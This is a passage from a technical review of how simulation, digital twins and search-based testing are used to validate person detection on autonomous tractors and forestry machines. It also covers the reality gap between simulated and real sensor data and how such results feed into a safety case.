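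Hadj-Bachir, de Souza and colleagues (2021), in *Modelling of LIDAR sensor disturbances by solid airborne particles*, measured how dust affects lidar before modelling it. They placed a car 16 m and a truck 40 m from two lidars in a garage and released clouds of flour, cement or calcium carbonate. In one series, with the cloud 6 m from the sensor, thin dust produced a few false echoes but left both vehicles visible, while dense dust hid them completely. Their model, ALDUS, therefore weakens the echoes from objects and adds echoes from the cloud.

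Hadj-Bachir and colleagues found good agreement between simulated and real lidar images, but they do not quantify the error. ALDUS also assumes round particles spread evenly through the cloud. Dust behind a harrow is thick near the ground, patchy higher up and always moving, so the model would need further work before it could represent field conditions.

The lidar's settings also matter, because a pulse that passes through dust can return several echoes and the sensor may report only the strongest. *Autoware in Construction* (2026) found that dense dust close to the sensor then dominates the data. Its filter marks echoes below an intensity threshold as dust. The threshold is different for each lidar because intensity scales vary between manufacturers and models. In the paper's example, a mannequin behind the dust stayed above the threshold, but the filter might remove a person in black cotton,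 since dark clothing also returns a weak echo. A simulation can reveal this danger only if its lidar model produces realistic intensities as well as distances.

Foliage raises a different problem because a laser beam has width. A beam that spreads by 3 milliradians is 45 mm wide at 15 m, so it can strike a 4 mm stalk and the person behind it at once, while a simple simulated ray would hit only one of them. *A multilevel simulation framework for highly automated harvest processes* (Redenius, Dingwerth and colleagues, 2017) describes three solutions tried with the harvester maker CLAAS. One replays distances measured in a real crop, and another uses simple shapes with measured amounts of random error. The most detailed uses 3D plants and groups many rays into one beam, then reports the shortest distance or a chosen percentile. The team set and checked the models using real test plots with different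 crop densities, including 200 and 600 plants per square metre. None of the plots contained a person, because the aim was to steer along the edge of the crop.

Radar is the hardest sensor to simulate. *RadarGen* (2025) explains that solving the equations of electromagnetism directly is accurate but too slow for practical use, so most simulators trace rays from surface to surface and use the material to calculate how much of the signal comes back. *Sim2Radar* (Bejerano, Tondolo and colleagues, 2026) did this for indoor corridors, with up to two reflections per ray. The simulated radar produced an average of 251 points per image, compared with 2,057 for the real one.

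The simulated data were still useful for training. When Bejerano and colleagues trained a door detector on them before training it on real data, average precision, a common measure of detection accuracy, rose from 63.9% to 67.5%. Such a difference between simulated and real data is tolerable in training because the network learns from real data afterwards. A test has no later step to correct for it. A detector that fails on 251 simulated points might work well on 2,057 real ones, or it might pass in simulation and fail in practice because the missing points confuse it.

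How realistic a model must be depends on what the developer wants to test. *RadaRays* (2023) used simulated radar to estimate a robot's own movement and got results close to those from a real sensor. A more elaborate reflection model made the images more realistic but did not significantly improve the estimates. That task relies mostly on echoes from walls and other large structures. A person lying in wet grass returns a faint echo among many others, so a radar model that is good enough for navigation could still give wrong results for detection.

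### Replay, software-in-the-loop and hardware-in-the-loop

Developers can avoid sensor models by replaying recorded data, as the AI-TEST-FIELD project does. The dust and light are real, but the recording stays the same whatever the detector does. If a new network detects a person two seconds earlier, the replay shows the earlier detection, but the developer has to calculate how the tractor would have responded.

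In a closed-loop simulation, braking changes what the sensors record next, an effect missing from a replay recorded on a tractor that never braked. When the tractor with the disc harrow brakes, its front dips and the camera points further down. With a tailwind, the dust trailing behind the tractor may catch up and surround it. The detector could then lose the person, and badly written control software might release the brakes.

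Closed-loop tests differ in how much of the real system they include. Model-in-the-loop tests come first and use a simplified model in place of the finished program. Software-in-the-loop tests run the machine's real program on an ordinary computer, and hardware-in-the-loop tests run it on the computer intended for the vehicle. In a hardware-in-the-loop test, the simulator feeds artificial sensor data into that computer and uses its output to update the virtual world (*vEDGAR*, 2025).

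The computer that runs a neural network can affect its output. Developers often reduce a network's numerical precision so that it fits on a small computer, which may push a borderline score below the detection threshold. A slower computer also delays detection. If a workstation processes an image in 50 ms and the tractor's computer takes 330 ms, a tractor at 12 km/h travels an extra 0.9 m before it gets the result. The drawback of hardware tests is that the simulator must run in real time. A software test can take ten seconds to render one image of backlit dust, but a hardware test at three images per second must render each one in a third of a second.

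### What Oz's simulated missions found

The Oz study is the most informative comparison of simulation with field tests in agriculture. Oz weighs about 120 kg with its tools and moves at 0.4 m/s. It follows rows of vegetables with a 2D lidar and uses cameras to find the red stakes that mark the ends of the rows. Naïo already had a software-in-the-loop simulator but used it for little more than running one standard mission before each field test. A team from the French research laboratory LAAS wanted to know what it would find by simulating a wider range of missions.

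The researchers described fields and missions with 15 parameters, including ground roughness, row spacing and plant density. A program chose the values at random and built 80 fields. Oz ran five times in each field, and each run took about three and a half minutes. Neither LAAS nor Naïo knew the software's faults when the researchers designed the tests, and LAAS did not see the field results until the final comparison.

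Oz failed 192 of the 400 runs (48%), although the same software had passed Naïo's standard mission. In 142 runs it hit something, usually while turning or entering a row. Waeselynck and colleagues then compared the causes of failure with Naïo's notes from five field sessions.

| Problem | Field tests | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Bad U-turns that led into plants or the wrong row | Found | Found |
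| U-turns that took more space than allowed | Missed | Found |
| Wrong steering after losing the row | Found | Found |
| Poor alignment at the start of a row | Found | Found after a change to the checks |
| One red stake seen as two | Found | Missed |
| Stopping outside the field after skidding | Found | Missed |
| Failure to recognise the end of a row | Seen rarely, after the five sessions | Found, cause unknown |
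| Late stop after an error | Never seen | False result from faulty simulation code |
| Excess speed downhill | Never seen | False result from simplified physics |

The simulation exposed the U-turn fault, which had caused most of the field failures, and Naïo rewrote the U-turn function from scratch. A realistic model of wheels on soil had overloaded a powerful workstation, so the simulation modelled the wheels as plain cylinders without ground friction. A virtual field with such crude physics can evidently be enough to find faults in planning and control.

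The faults that simulation missed are more relevant to a learned detector. Oz sometimes detected one stake as two in real camera images, but never in simulation, because the simulated images were too clean. This was the only fault in the comparison that came from interpreting images. No scene contained a person, so the study provides no evidence that simulation would reveal a detector's failures to detect people.

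Faulty simulation code made Oz appear to stop late, an error that wastes an engineer's time. A similar error could make a machine appear to stop early, and this could hide a real danger because there would be no failed run to investigate.

In 23 of the 80 fields, Oz passed some of the five identical runs and failed others, so a single pass proves little in simulation too. *Testing a non-deterministic robot in simulation* examines how to divide testing effort between repeating runs in the same simulated world and creating new worlds, also using an agricultural weeding robot.

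### A combine harvester in fog and a tractor in CARLA

Tola and Larsen simulated a combine harvester that had to stop for obstacles. Their paper, in *Proceedings of the 18th International Overture Workshop* (edited by Fitzgerald, Oda and Macedo, 2021), uses co-simulation, which connects models built in different programs so they can exchange data as they run. One model simulated the combine's movement, another steered it, and a safety controller stopped it if a detected obstacle was within the calculated braking distance.

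Tola and Larsen used a very simple sensor model that represented the camera, lidar and radar together as a ring around the combine. The system detected every obstacle inside the ring and none outside it. Fog and heavy rain reduced the outer radius to 2 m. To represent inaccurate sensors, the researchers enlarged the blind area next to the machine from 0.5 m to 1 m. They ran 12 simulations with two obstacle maps and speeds of 1, 2 and 3 m/s.

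The combine stopped in time in the fog and rain scenarios but drove over the obstacles in some of the runs with inaccurate sensors. These results reflect the braking rule, because the simulation always detected obstacles inside the ring. They also depend on how quickly the simulated combine reacts and brakes. With the one-second delay and the braking rate assumed earlier for the tractor, a machine needs 1.2 m to stop from 1 m/s, 2.7 m from 2 m/s and 4.5 m from 3 m/s, so only at the lowest speed would it stop within the 2 m that the fog allowed. Tola and Larsen say that nobody had yet validated their model and that the results count as evidence only after validation.

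Fraunhofer IESE, a German research institute for software engineering, has built a more detailed environment. Its *Virtuelle Validierung ersetzt aufwendige Feldtests in der Landwirtschaft* (2024) describes a CARLA simulation of autonomous tractors for the company Balanced Engineering. The institute's tool, FERAL, connects CARLA to models of the sensors, control units and actuators. The team tested the tractors in different weather and with different obstacles, and automated the tests so they could be rerun whenever the software changed. It also analysed the processor load, which affects how soon a detector can respond.

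Fraunhofer IESE claims in the title of this account that virtual validation replaces costly field tests, but it does not report the number of scenarios, a detection rate or a comparison with a real tractor. The public material therefore does not support the claim for person detection. It does show that developers can adapt a car simulator to farm scenes and run it as part of routine software development.

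### Buying simulated tests as a service

A small manufacturer no longer has to build all this itself, because the European test network agrifoodTEF offers simulated tests by AstaZero, a Swedish organisation with a background in car testing. According to agrifoodTEF's *Simulation-based Testing for Automated Agricultural Machines*, the tests cover obstacle detection, sensor fusion, emergency stops and geofencing, which keeps a machine inside set boundaries. AstaZero adapts the scenarios to the customer's machine and can work remotely or on site. LNE in France also offers virtual tests, which cover, for example, how robots cooperate and their communication links, according to agrifoodTEF's *Automatic machines and Agricultural robots*.

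AstaZero promises customers compliance with ISO 18497 and a wider operational design domain (ODD) without loss of safety. Its description of the service leaves out how many scenarios a customer gets, how the sensor models handle dust and what detection rate counts as a pass. A buyer should ask for all three, because passing every scenario means little if the simulated air was always clear.

Other companies sell tools instead of finished tests. AVL's *Optimizing Autonomous Mobility in Off-Road Environments through Virtual Testing* (2025) presents TERRA-V, a CARLA-based product that can include the customer's software or hardware and scores each run automatically. IAV's *From Data Overload and Multimodal Inputs to the Test Scenario* (2025) announces Mela, an AI product that turns text, images and video from real tests into simulated scenarios. IAV, an engineering company, demonstrated Mela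 at the Agritechnica trade fair in November 2025. Mela could help a developer recreate a near miss, but the developer would still have to check that it had put the person, the sun and the dust in the right places.

### Letting a program look for failures

Random scenes, as in the Oz study, take no account of earlier results. In search-based testing, a program uses each result to decide which scene to try next. It works as follows:

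1. Developers describe the scene with adjustable parameters and take the permitted range of each from the ODD.
2. They define a danger score that a computer can calculate after each run, such as the distance at which the detector first reports the person. A shorter distance means more danger.
3. An optimiser runs a few random scenes, then tries variations of the most dangerous one.
4. The search stops when it has used up its budget of runs.

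In this example, the tractor with the disc harrow drives at 12 km/h towards a crouching child, with the sun straight ahead. The optimiser can vary the visibility between 50 and 200 m and the sun height between 0° and 60°. The hazard zone reaches 5 m ahead of the camera and the tractor needs 5.2 m to stop, so a first detection closer than 10.2 m counts as a failure. The search is limited to ten runs. The optimiser starts with four random scenes, then changes one parameter at a time and keeps the change if detection comes later. The distances below are invented.

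| Run | Visibility | Sun height | First detection | Optimiser's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 m | 50° | 24 m | – |
| 2 | 120 m | 15° | 17 m | Start from here |
| 3 | 60 m | 40° | 19 m | – |
| 4 | 150 m | 30° | 22 m | – |
| 5 | 80 m | 15° | 14 m | Keep |
| 6 | 80 m | 25° | 16 m | Reject |
| 7 | 80 m | 8° | 11 m | Keep |
| 8 | 60 m | 8° | 8 m | Keep (failure) |
| 9 | 60 m | 4° | 9 m | Reject (failure) |
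| 10 | 50 m | 8° | 7 m | Keep (failure) |

The search found its first failure in the eighth run. If the detector fails only when visibility is at most 65 m and the sun is at most 8° high, failures occupy about 1.3% of the permitted range, and ten random scenes would have had only a 13% chance of including one. The distance shrank steadily as conditions worsened, which guided the optimiser towards the failure.

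This advantage depends on a good danger score. If the detector never reports the child in several scenes, those scenes all have a detection distance of zero and the optimiser cannot rank them. Instead, a developer could use the network's highest score for "person" at a distance of 10 m, including scores below the detection threshold. A fall from 0.9 to 0.6 would then give a warning even though the network still detected the child in both scenes.

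Search takes a lot of computing. At the speed of the Oz simulator, 500 scenes with five repeats each would take six days. Waeselynck and colleagues left search methods for future work, partly because of the long runs and inconsistent results. AVL advertises AI that generates critical scenarios for TERRA-V, but gives no results for farm machines. It is therefore not yet known whether search would find many unknown failures in a tractor's person detector.

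### What a search cannot establish

A search that finds no failure is weak evidence of safety. The optimiser may settle on the worst scene in one part of the range and never test scenes elsewhere. If the detector works perfectly right up to the edge of a small group of dangerous scenes, the score gives the optimiser no direction to follow towards them. The search is then little better than random selection, which easily misses rare dangers. No optimiser can find a failure that depends on something the simulator doesn't model, such as a spider's web on the lens.

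A failed simulated test is more informative than a passed one, but an optimiser will find failures caused by errors in the simulator as readily as those caused by weaknesses in the detector. For example, the detector may miss a child whose jacket is exactly the colour of the stubble in the simulation, but that match may be unrealistic. Engineers therefore have to inspect the scenes that a search returns and, where possible, restage the worst ones with a dummy.

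The share of failures in a search also says little about how often the detector will fail in use. In the example, three of the ten runs failed, because the optimiser went looking for trouble. Thick dust and very low sun might coincide in only one of every 2,000 encounters with a person. To estimate the real rate, a developer would have to test ordinary and dangerous scenes separately and weight each result by how often such scenes occur:

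miss rate = p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀,

where p is the share of dangerous encounters, and m₁ and m₀ are the miss rates in dangerous and ordinary ones.

If the detector misses the person in 60 of 100 randomly chosen dangerous scenes, such scenes add 0.0005 × 0.6 = 0.0003 to the overall miss rate, or three misses in 10,000 encounters. If it misses nobody in 100 ordinary scenes, m₀ could still be as high as 3% at 95% confidence. The overall rate could therefore be between about 0.03% and 3%. To narrow that range, the developer needs to test many more ordinary scenes, which a search is designed to avoid, and needs a realistic value for p. Nobody seems to have measured how often people crouch in front of tractors in dust and low sun.

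## Digital twins and whether simulated results hold in the field

A simulated test shows how a detector responds to computed images of stubble, dust and a crouching child. The result applies to a real field only if the detector would respond the same way to real images of the same scene. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026), which deals with road vehicles, defines the reality gap as the difference between a simulated observation or behaviour and its real counterpart, and notes that this gap can change the verdict of an individual test. To measure the gap, developers need real scenes and simulated copies of them. Providing those copies is the main use of a digital twin in safety assurance.

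### What makes a model a twin

A general simulation represents a type of machine or place. CropCraft, for instance, generates a plausible but fictional maize field. A digital twin represents one particular tractor or field, and data from the original keep it up to date. The strictest definition requires a live link between the two, but many projects use the term for models without one.

*Digital Twin Modeling of a Highly Automated Agricultural Tractor* (Hallman, Pindl and Oksanen, 2026) describes a typical case from the Technical University of Munich. The researchers took the shape of their research tractor from the computer game Farming Simulator 25, estimated the axle weights from it and used the simulation program's default values for tyre friction. The virtual tractor accepts the same control messages as the real one, but over a virtual network inside a computer, and it receives nothing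 from the real tractor.

In steering tests, the digital twin's average front-axle angle differed from the real tractor's by 1% to 11%. In tests where the rear axle also steered, its average angle differed by up to 37%. Acceleration matched poorly, because the model has a simple stepped gearbox and the real tractor has a continuously variable one. Hallman and colleagues did not model the suspension, the brakes or any camera or lidar, so their twin cannot yet show whether the tractor would detect a person or stop in time.

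Checking a detector does not require a live link. If a tractor missed a dummy at 14:20 on 12 August, the twin has to show the field at that moment rather than its current state. Developers can recreate those conditions from stored records if they have the necessary measurements for every field test.

### Building a twin and keeping it current

The most detailed public account of this work is *Digital Solutions for Forestry* (Saloniemi, 2026), which collects the results of the European project AGRARSENSE and the related Finnish project AIFor. Lapland University of Applied Sciences built a forestry simulator with digital twins of two sites, Hirvas in Finland and Vindeln in Sweden.

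Drone surveys of Vindeln measured the height of the ground and of the tree canopy. At each point, a program placed a 3D tree of about the measured canopy height, with an approximate mix of species overall. It scattered rocks, stumps and undergrowth at random. In one small area around a large boulder, the team also made 30 laser scans and rebuilt the scene by hand. Only this area can be compared with the real forest tree by tree. Elsewhere, a simulated person may stand behind a trunk where the real forest has a gap.

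Survey data can also make a twin too easy for the detector. At Hirvas, a tree-finding program applied to drone data found 539 trees per hectare where measurements on the ground gave 1,000. In a second area it found 216 to 264 instead of 1,300 to 1,400, although the areas compared were not identical. The Hirvas map took its trees from canopy heights and not from this program. But suppose a developer did rely on such a count. If trunks are 20 cm thick and stand at random, the chance of a clear view over 30 m is

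e^(−0.135 × 0.2 × 30) ≈ 0.44

with 1,350 trees per hectare (0.135 per square metre), and 0.86 with 250. The simulated forest would hide far fewer people than the real one.

A twin of the stubble field would need four kinds of record:

- A survey of the ground, the hedges and the exact position of each dummy.
- A calibration of the camera's position, angle and lens. An error of one degree in its tilt moves a point 10 m away by 17 cm, about the thickness of a child lying on the ground.
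- The state of the crop on the day of the test, including its height, density and colour. Young maize can grow several centimetres a day, so a twin that is two weeks old may leave a crouching child visible whom the real crop would hide.
- A weather log. The Lapland simulator calculates the sun's position from the date, time and place, but developers have to measure cloud and dust. Dust is the hardest, because a visibility meter gives only one value at one point in an uneven cloud.

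According to *Field2Sim* (2025), even simulations with modern rendering use plant models that look different from real greenhouse crops. The project therefore turns photographs taken in the field into simulated plants.

The machine model also needs to be corrected against the real machine. Researchers at Luleå University of Technology in Sweden built a digital twin of AORO, a 10-tonne forestry vehicle. *Autonomous Offroad Vehicle Real-Time Multi-Physics Digital Twin* (2026) reports that the real vehicle's hydraulic motors needed a pressure difference of 12.8 bar to drive at 0.75 m/s on flat ground, while the twin's needed only 4.6 bar. The team added a simulated brake to each wheel and tightened it until the twin also needed 12.8 bar.

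Such a correction is legitimate, but the team produced the agreement at 0.75 m/s by making it, so that agreement is no evidence that the twin is right. For road vehicles, *Towards a Generally Accepted Validation Methodology for Sensor Models* (Rosenberger, Wendler and colleagues, 2019) requires that the scenes used to validate a model differ from those used to adjust it. On a farm, developers could adjust the dust model using Monday's recordings and check it against Thursday's.

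### What farm and forest projects have measured

In *Concept of a Test Environment for the Automated Evaluation of Algorithms*, Krause, Röttgermann and colleagues (2022) describe a simulated model of the rail carrier used in AI-TEST-FIELD, the project with the rail through the crops. The model helped them design the testbed before they built the track. They report no comparison between a detector's results in the model and on the finished track, but the track's surveyed dummies and repeatable path would suit such a comparison well.

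LEMKEN and TH Köln, a university of applied sciences, came closer to a paired test. A rear-facing camera on the front beam of a cultivator films the tines, and software checks the images for wear and damage. In *Methodical Approach of Highly Realistic Virtual Test Environments*, Röttgermann, Albrecht and colleagues recreate recorded images from this camera in a virtual scene and run the detection software on the copies. Their abstract mentions preliminary results but gives no figures. A tine is also much easier to reproduce than a person, because it is rigid and stays at nearly the same distance from the camera.

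AGRARSENSE measured how realistic its virtual camera was. The Swedish research institute RISE set up a real camera in front of a colour chart, copied the scene and lighting in the simulator, and calculated ΔE, a measure of how different two colours look to a person. The virtual camera's colour errors were small, between 2.56 and 3.36, while the real camera's varied more because of the spectrum of the lamps. The virtual camera's consistency is reassuring about the software, but a faithful digital twin should also reproduce the real camera's errors.

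RISE then compared simulated and real colours at Vindeln. Most of the simulated seasons came acceptably close to the real reference, taken on a cloudy autumn day, but simulated autumn was noticeably further off. The team traced the problem to the vegetation, where the simulated trees did not shed leaves realistically and had foliage that was too uniform. It then refined the vegetation, which it could hardly have done from laboratory tests alone.

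The twin was also used to test person detection. A simulated forestry shuttle drove at about 5 km/h towards a human model in 50 runs, all in clear daylight. According to Saloniemi, the detector found the model in every run, the stop command came an average of 73 ms after detection, and the shuttle stopped with an average of 12 m to spare. With only 50 runs, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 6% at 95% confidence, even in such easy scenes. Saloniemi reports no matching runs with a real shuttle and a dummy, so the results show only how the detector behaves in the twin.

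The best figure for how well learning in a virtual forest carries over to a real one comes from log detection. *Log Detection For Autonomous Forwarding Using Auto-Annotated Data* (2024) describes how the Luleå team linked its vehicle twin to a virtual environment with an emulated stereo camera. A network trained only on the resulting images reached an average precision of 36% on a difficult set of real photographs. Networks trained on *SimForest* (2025), a set of 5,000 images from the Vindeln twin, reached 92% for tree trunks, but the account of that result mentions no test on real photographs. The two figures come from different objects and networks, so their difference does not measure the gap between simulated and real performance. Luleå University of Technology's *Automatic data labeling can make forestry safer* (2025) adds that the largest errors often occurred for logs that were far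 away or in shade, and that adding a small amount of real data to the synthetic images can improve accuracy.

### Comparing sensor data, detections and decisions

A digital twin can misrepresent the sensor data, the detector's output or the machine's response. Almost no published agricultural studies measure any of these errors for people in front of a machine, so the methods below come mainly from research on road vehicles.

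Rosenberger and colleagues show why looking at plots, as engineers often do, is not enough to judge simulated sensor data. They recorded lidar data in a car park and simulated the same scene, and some of the results looked convincing. They then divided the space into cells and measured what fraction of the cells with a real lidar point also had a simulated one. This fraction, the occupied cells ratio, is 1 for a perfect match, and it fell as the objects got farther away. They conclude that every simulation they examined fails if the requirement is a close match at long range.

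Errors in surveyed positions can lower the ratio even when the lidar model is perfect. A person 50 cm wide covers five cells of 10 cm, so if the survey puts the person 10 cm too far to the left, only four cells match and the ratio drops to 0.8. Rosenberger and colleagues had positions accurate to about 10 cm and advise using cells ten times larger than the position error for a meaningful result. Their cells would then be 1 m wide, too coarse to show much of a person. The ratio also ignores simulated points where the real lidar recorded nothing, so it would not reveal that a dust model produces too many false echoes.

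In *Statistical Evaluation of Radar Simulation Models Towards Real Data*, a master's thesis with Volvo Cars, Wikman and Nilsen (2025) compared whole distributions of real and simulated radar detections. They used recordings from standard crash-avoidance tests, including one in which a cyclist emerges from behind an obstruction. For each quantity, such as distance, they plotted one curve for the real radar and one for the simulated radar, each showing the share of detections at or below every value. The area between the two curves measures the disagreement. If every simulated distance is 0.3 m too long, the area is 0.3 m, and a further step identifies the error as a constant offset that engineers can remove.

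The simulated radar tended to produce more detections than the real one. In Sim2Radar's indoor corridors, the simulation produced far fewer than the real radar, so no general correction factor exists. Wikman and Nilsen consider their method useful for statistical approximation but perhaps not for final certification.

Simulated camera images can differ greatly from real ones. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) compared the two using structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images. Pure simulation scored 0.21 against real camera images, and a mixed-reality set-up, which combines real and virtual elements, scored 0.93. The study found that the poor camera match in pure simulation contributed to driving failures. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) lists some likely causes of the mismatch, including simplified rendering and camera models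 that treat the lens as an ideal pinhole.

At the next level, developers run the same detector on the real and simulated versions of a scene and compare whether it reports the person, at what distance and with what score. They need to compare the machine's decisions separately, because the same error can be harmless or serious depending on speed. Suppose the detector first reports a person at 16 m in the twin and at 13 m in the field. At 12 km/h, the tractor with the disc harrow must detect the person at least 10.2 m away, so the detector passes in both. At 18 km/h, the required distance is 14.2 m, so the detector passes in the twin but fails in the field.

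Errors can also cancel out. If the twin detects people 3 m too early but overestimates the braking distance by 3 m, the simulated tractor stops in the right place, and checking only the stopping position would not reveal either error. A later update that corrects only the brakes would then make the simulated stopping position less accurate.

### Why a realistic image can mislead a network

People judge a simulated image by features such as natural colours and believable shadows, but a network may respond to fine texture, sensor noise or edge sharpness, which hardly affect how real the image looks. The network can also give the same output for a real image and its simulated copy while using different parts of the picture.

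Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026) examined this possibility in road scenes in *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*. They paired real photographs with synthetic versions from ten image generators. Three fixed networks processed each pair, one to choose a steering angle and two to mark the drivable road and the lane lines. For every image, a program searched for a small change to the pixels that would shift the network's output by a set amount. The pixels that changed most form a map of the evidence behind the output, and the difference between the real and synthetic images' maps shows how far that evidence has moved.

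The similarity of these maps was at most weakly and inconsistently related to the similarity of the images or the outputs. For example, a steering network might output the same angle for both images but rely on the lane edges in one and on a flaw in the sky in the other. Similarly, in a simulated wheat field, a network might detect a child by a rendered outline that is sharper than everything around it, and then miss a real child whose edges are softened by dust.

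None of the three networks detects people. The maps are estimates that depend on the search settings. The method can find suspicious pairs, but a good match does not prove that a simulation is valid.

In *Towards Virtual Testing of Perception in the Railway Domain*, Wild, Becker and colleagues cite experiments with German and American road scenes in which detection suffered badly when training and test data differed in features such as lane width. These differences mattered more than visual realism. For a farm twin, the right row spacing and amount of straw on the ground may therefore matter more than perfect reflections on the tractor's bonnet.

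### Three hundred paired scenes

This example uses invented figures. Developers stage 300 scenes with a dummy in a stubble field, varying distance, posture, light and dust, and rebuild each scene in the digital twin. They then run the same network on both versions.

| | Missed in the field | Detected in the field | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed in the twin | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Detected in the twin | 11 | 283 | 294 |
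| Total | 15 | 285 | 300 |

The detector's miss rate is 2% in the digital twin and 5% in the field, so the twin underestimates the miss rate by a factor of 2.5. The twin also predicted only 4 of the 15 real misses.

Multiplying every simulated miss rate by 2.5 corrects the average for these 300 scenes but does not show which scenes are dangerous. Suppose a revised twin produces 15 misses, all in scenes where the real detector found the dummy. Both miss rates are now 5%, but the twin has predicted none of the real misses, and the developers would retrain the network on scenes the detector already handled correctly.

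The share of scenes in which twin and field give the same result is hardly more informative. In the invented example, they agree in 287 of the 300 scenes, or 96%, but a useless twin in which the detector never missed anyone would agree with the field in 285, or 95%. Nearly all of the agreement comes from easy scenes that any twin would get right. *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (2026) used this kind of measure on 53 pairs of real and simulated images of car interiors, found 89% agreement, and concluded that simulation can be a reliable stand-in for early validation.

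The detector missed six scenes in the twin and also missed four of them in the field, so a simulated miss is well worth investigating. But a pass in this twin is almost worthless for showing that a scene is safe. Of the 294 scenes that passed, the detector missed 11 in the field, or 3.7%, compared with the 5% the developers would have expected before the simulation.

The 11 misses that the twin failed to predict are the most important to examine. If most of them combine dust with low sun, the error is probably in the dust model. If they have nothing in common, the cause may be something the twin leaves out. Some of the misses may be due to chance, so the developers have to repeat the doubtful scenes in both versions before they conclude that the twin is wrong.

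### The rarest scenes have the least data

Even 300 field tests give only an imprecise estimate of the share of misses the twin predicts. With 4 of 15 misses predicted, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 8% to 55%. A better detector would require more tests to reach the same precision. If it missed the dummy in only one scene in 1,000, the developers would need about 15,000 staged scenes to collect 15 misses.

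Developers most need simulation for scenes that are too rare or too dangerous to record, so they have little real data for checking whether those simulated scenes are accurate. For example, they can check a digital twin on standing dummies in clear air, but they want to use it for a crouching child in dust and low sun. Mohamad, Avula and colleagues (2024), in *Cybersecurity Pathways Towards CE-Certified Autonomous Forestry Machines*, note that forestry lacks comprehensive real data across different tasks and weather conditions, which is one reason for using simulation there.

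One approach is to validate the simulation's components separately. For person detection, these include the virtual sensor, the light and precipitation, the way people move, the terrain, the trees and what these hide from view. A developer can test a dust model in a chamber and compare a simulated walking figure with film of volunteers, without putting anyone in front of a tractor. This works best when the components act independently. Dust and low sun interact, because the bright haze they create also makes the camera shorten its exposure, which makes a child in the image darker. A dust model checked only under lamps could therefore pass its own test and still be wrong when the sun is low.

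Staging the scene with a dummy tests such combinations directly. Car developers already do this. Slides from IPG Automotive (2024), a maker of simulation software, describe test-track runs with balloon dummies. The team rebuilt the track, the vehicle's motion, the pedestrian and the radar in simulation to compare the outputs. A farm version could place a crouching child dummy in the dust from a real harrow on an evening with low sun. Twenty such runs would be too few to estimate a miss rate, but they could show whether the network's scores are consistently lower in the field than in the twin, even if it never misses the dummy.

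Wild and colleagues propose building most of the scene from recordings and simulating only the rare event, such as a vehicle stuck on a level crossing. A train fitted with sensors would record the actual line, and software would extract the track, trees and buildings. The same approach could put a simulated child into a copy of a real field built from recordings. So far it is a concept for railways without published results, and the child, the least tested part of the scene, would still be simulated.

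The remaining option is to claim less. Rosenberger and colleagues accept that nobody can prove a simulation valid in general. Developers can show that systematic attempts to refute it with real samples have failed, which supports claims only about the range those samples cover. A maker might then rely on the twin for standing and crouching people up to 15 m away, in dry stubble, with visibility above 80 m. If visibility were 60 m, a simulated pass would not count as evidence, but a simulated miss would still be a reason to test in the field. The maker would need field data from thicker dust before using the tractor in it.

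## Combining the evidence into a safety argument

The maker of the tractor with the disc harrow now has results from dummy trials, simulated runs, paired scenes in a digital twin and brake tests. None of them alone shows that the tractor can work unattended. A short braking distance, for instance, does not help a person whom the network never detects. The maker has to show how the results fit together, usually in a safety case. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, define a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment.

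### The claims for one tractor

Safety engineers often draw the argument in goal structuring notation (GSN). The UK Ministry of Defence's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees* describes GSN as a way to explain how the available evidence supports a top-level claim, for example that a system is tolerably safe. Rectangles contain goals, the claims that need support. Parallelograms contain strategies, which explain how the author divided a goal into smaller ones, and circles refer to evidence. Other shapes record context and assumptions. A small diamond under a goal marks it as unfinished, so a reviewer can see where support is missing. The full rules are in the Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021).

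The tractor's top goal could be "In its stated conditions of use, the tractor with its harrow comes to a standstill before a person enters the hazard zone, with no more than one exception per million operating hours." The context is dry wheat stubble, daylight, a top speed of 12 km/h, a limit on dust, and a hazard zone that reaches 5 m ahead of the camera. A sensible strategy is to split the goal into five smaller claims that follow the chain of events from the person to the standstill.

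| Claim | Evidence | Assumption behind the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions: the tractor works only in the stated conditions | Tests of the speed limiter and of the dust and light measurement, operator instructions | The tractor or its operator can tell when conditions exceed the limits |
| Data: the images cover the people and surroundings in the field | Comparison of the images with the operational design domain (ODD), label checks | The ODD names everything that affects the network |
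| Detector: the network reports a person at least 10.2 m from the camera and misses at most 1 in 1,000 | Dummy trials, worst-case tests, simulated runs | Dummies and simulated people are as hard to detect as real ones |
| Sensors: the camera delivers usable images, or the tractor notices that it does not | Outdoor measurements, weather-chamber tests, tests of a monitor | Fog and dust in the tests resemble those in the field |
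| Machine response: the tractor stops within 5.2 m, including a one-second delay | Brake tests with the harrow attached, timing on the tractor's computer | Load, ground and slope in the tests match those in use |

The paired scenes from the digital twin support the assumption that a simulated detection predicts a real one, so the maker should attach them to that assumption rather than directly to any of these claims. Search-based testing mostly produces counter-evidence, because each confirmed failure is a scene in which the detector claim is false.

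The conditions claim has to account for a large part of the risk. KANBrief (2025), a publication of the German commission KAN, notes that technical protective measures can hardly cover all relevant parameters at present. Organisational measures, such as keeping the working area largely clear, putting up signs and training people, have to cover the remaining risk. These measures suit a gated yard, but on open farmland a sign is weak evidence that no child will be lying in the stubble.

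The argument assumes that all five claims hold in the same situations. Suppose the maker tested both the network and the brakes on level ground. On a downhill slope of 10%, gravity reduces the braking deceleration by about 1 m/s², so the tractor needs 6.1 m to stop and must detect people 11.1 m away. Both tests were sound, but there is no evidence for the last 0.9 m of that detection distance. Someone has to check for such gaps between the claims, because a diagram can show evidence under every goal and still contain them.

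### What AMLAS adds for the learned part

AMLAS, a method from the University of York, supplies GSN patterns for a machine-learning component, which the developer fills in with details of the network. The method has six stages: scoping, safety requirements, data management, model learning, model verification and deployment. Developers return to an earlier stage whenever a later one reveals a problem. For example, if verification shows that the network misses kneeling people, they may need more images or a different requirement.

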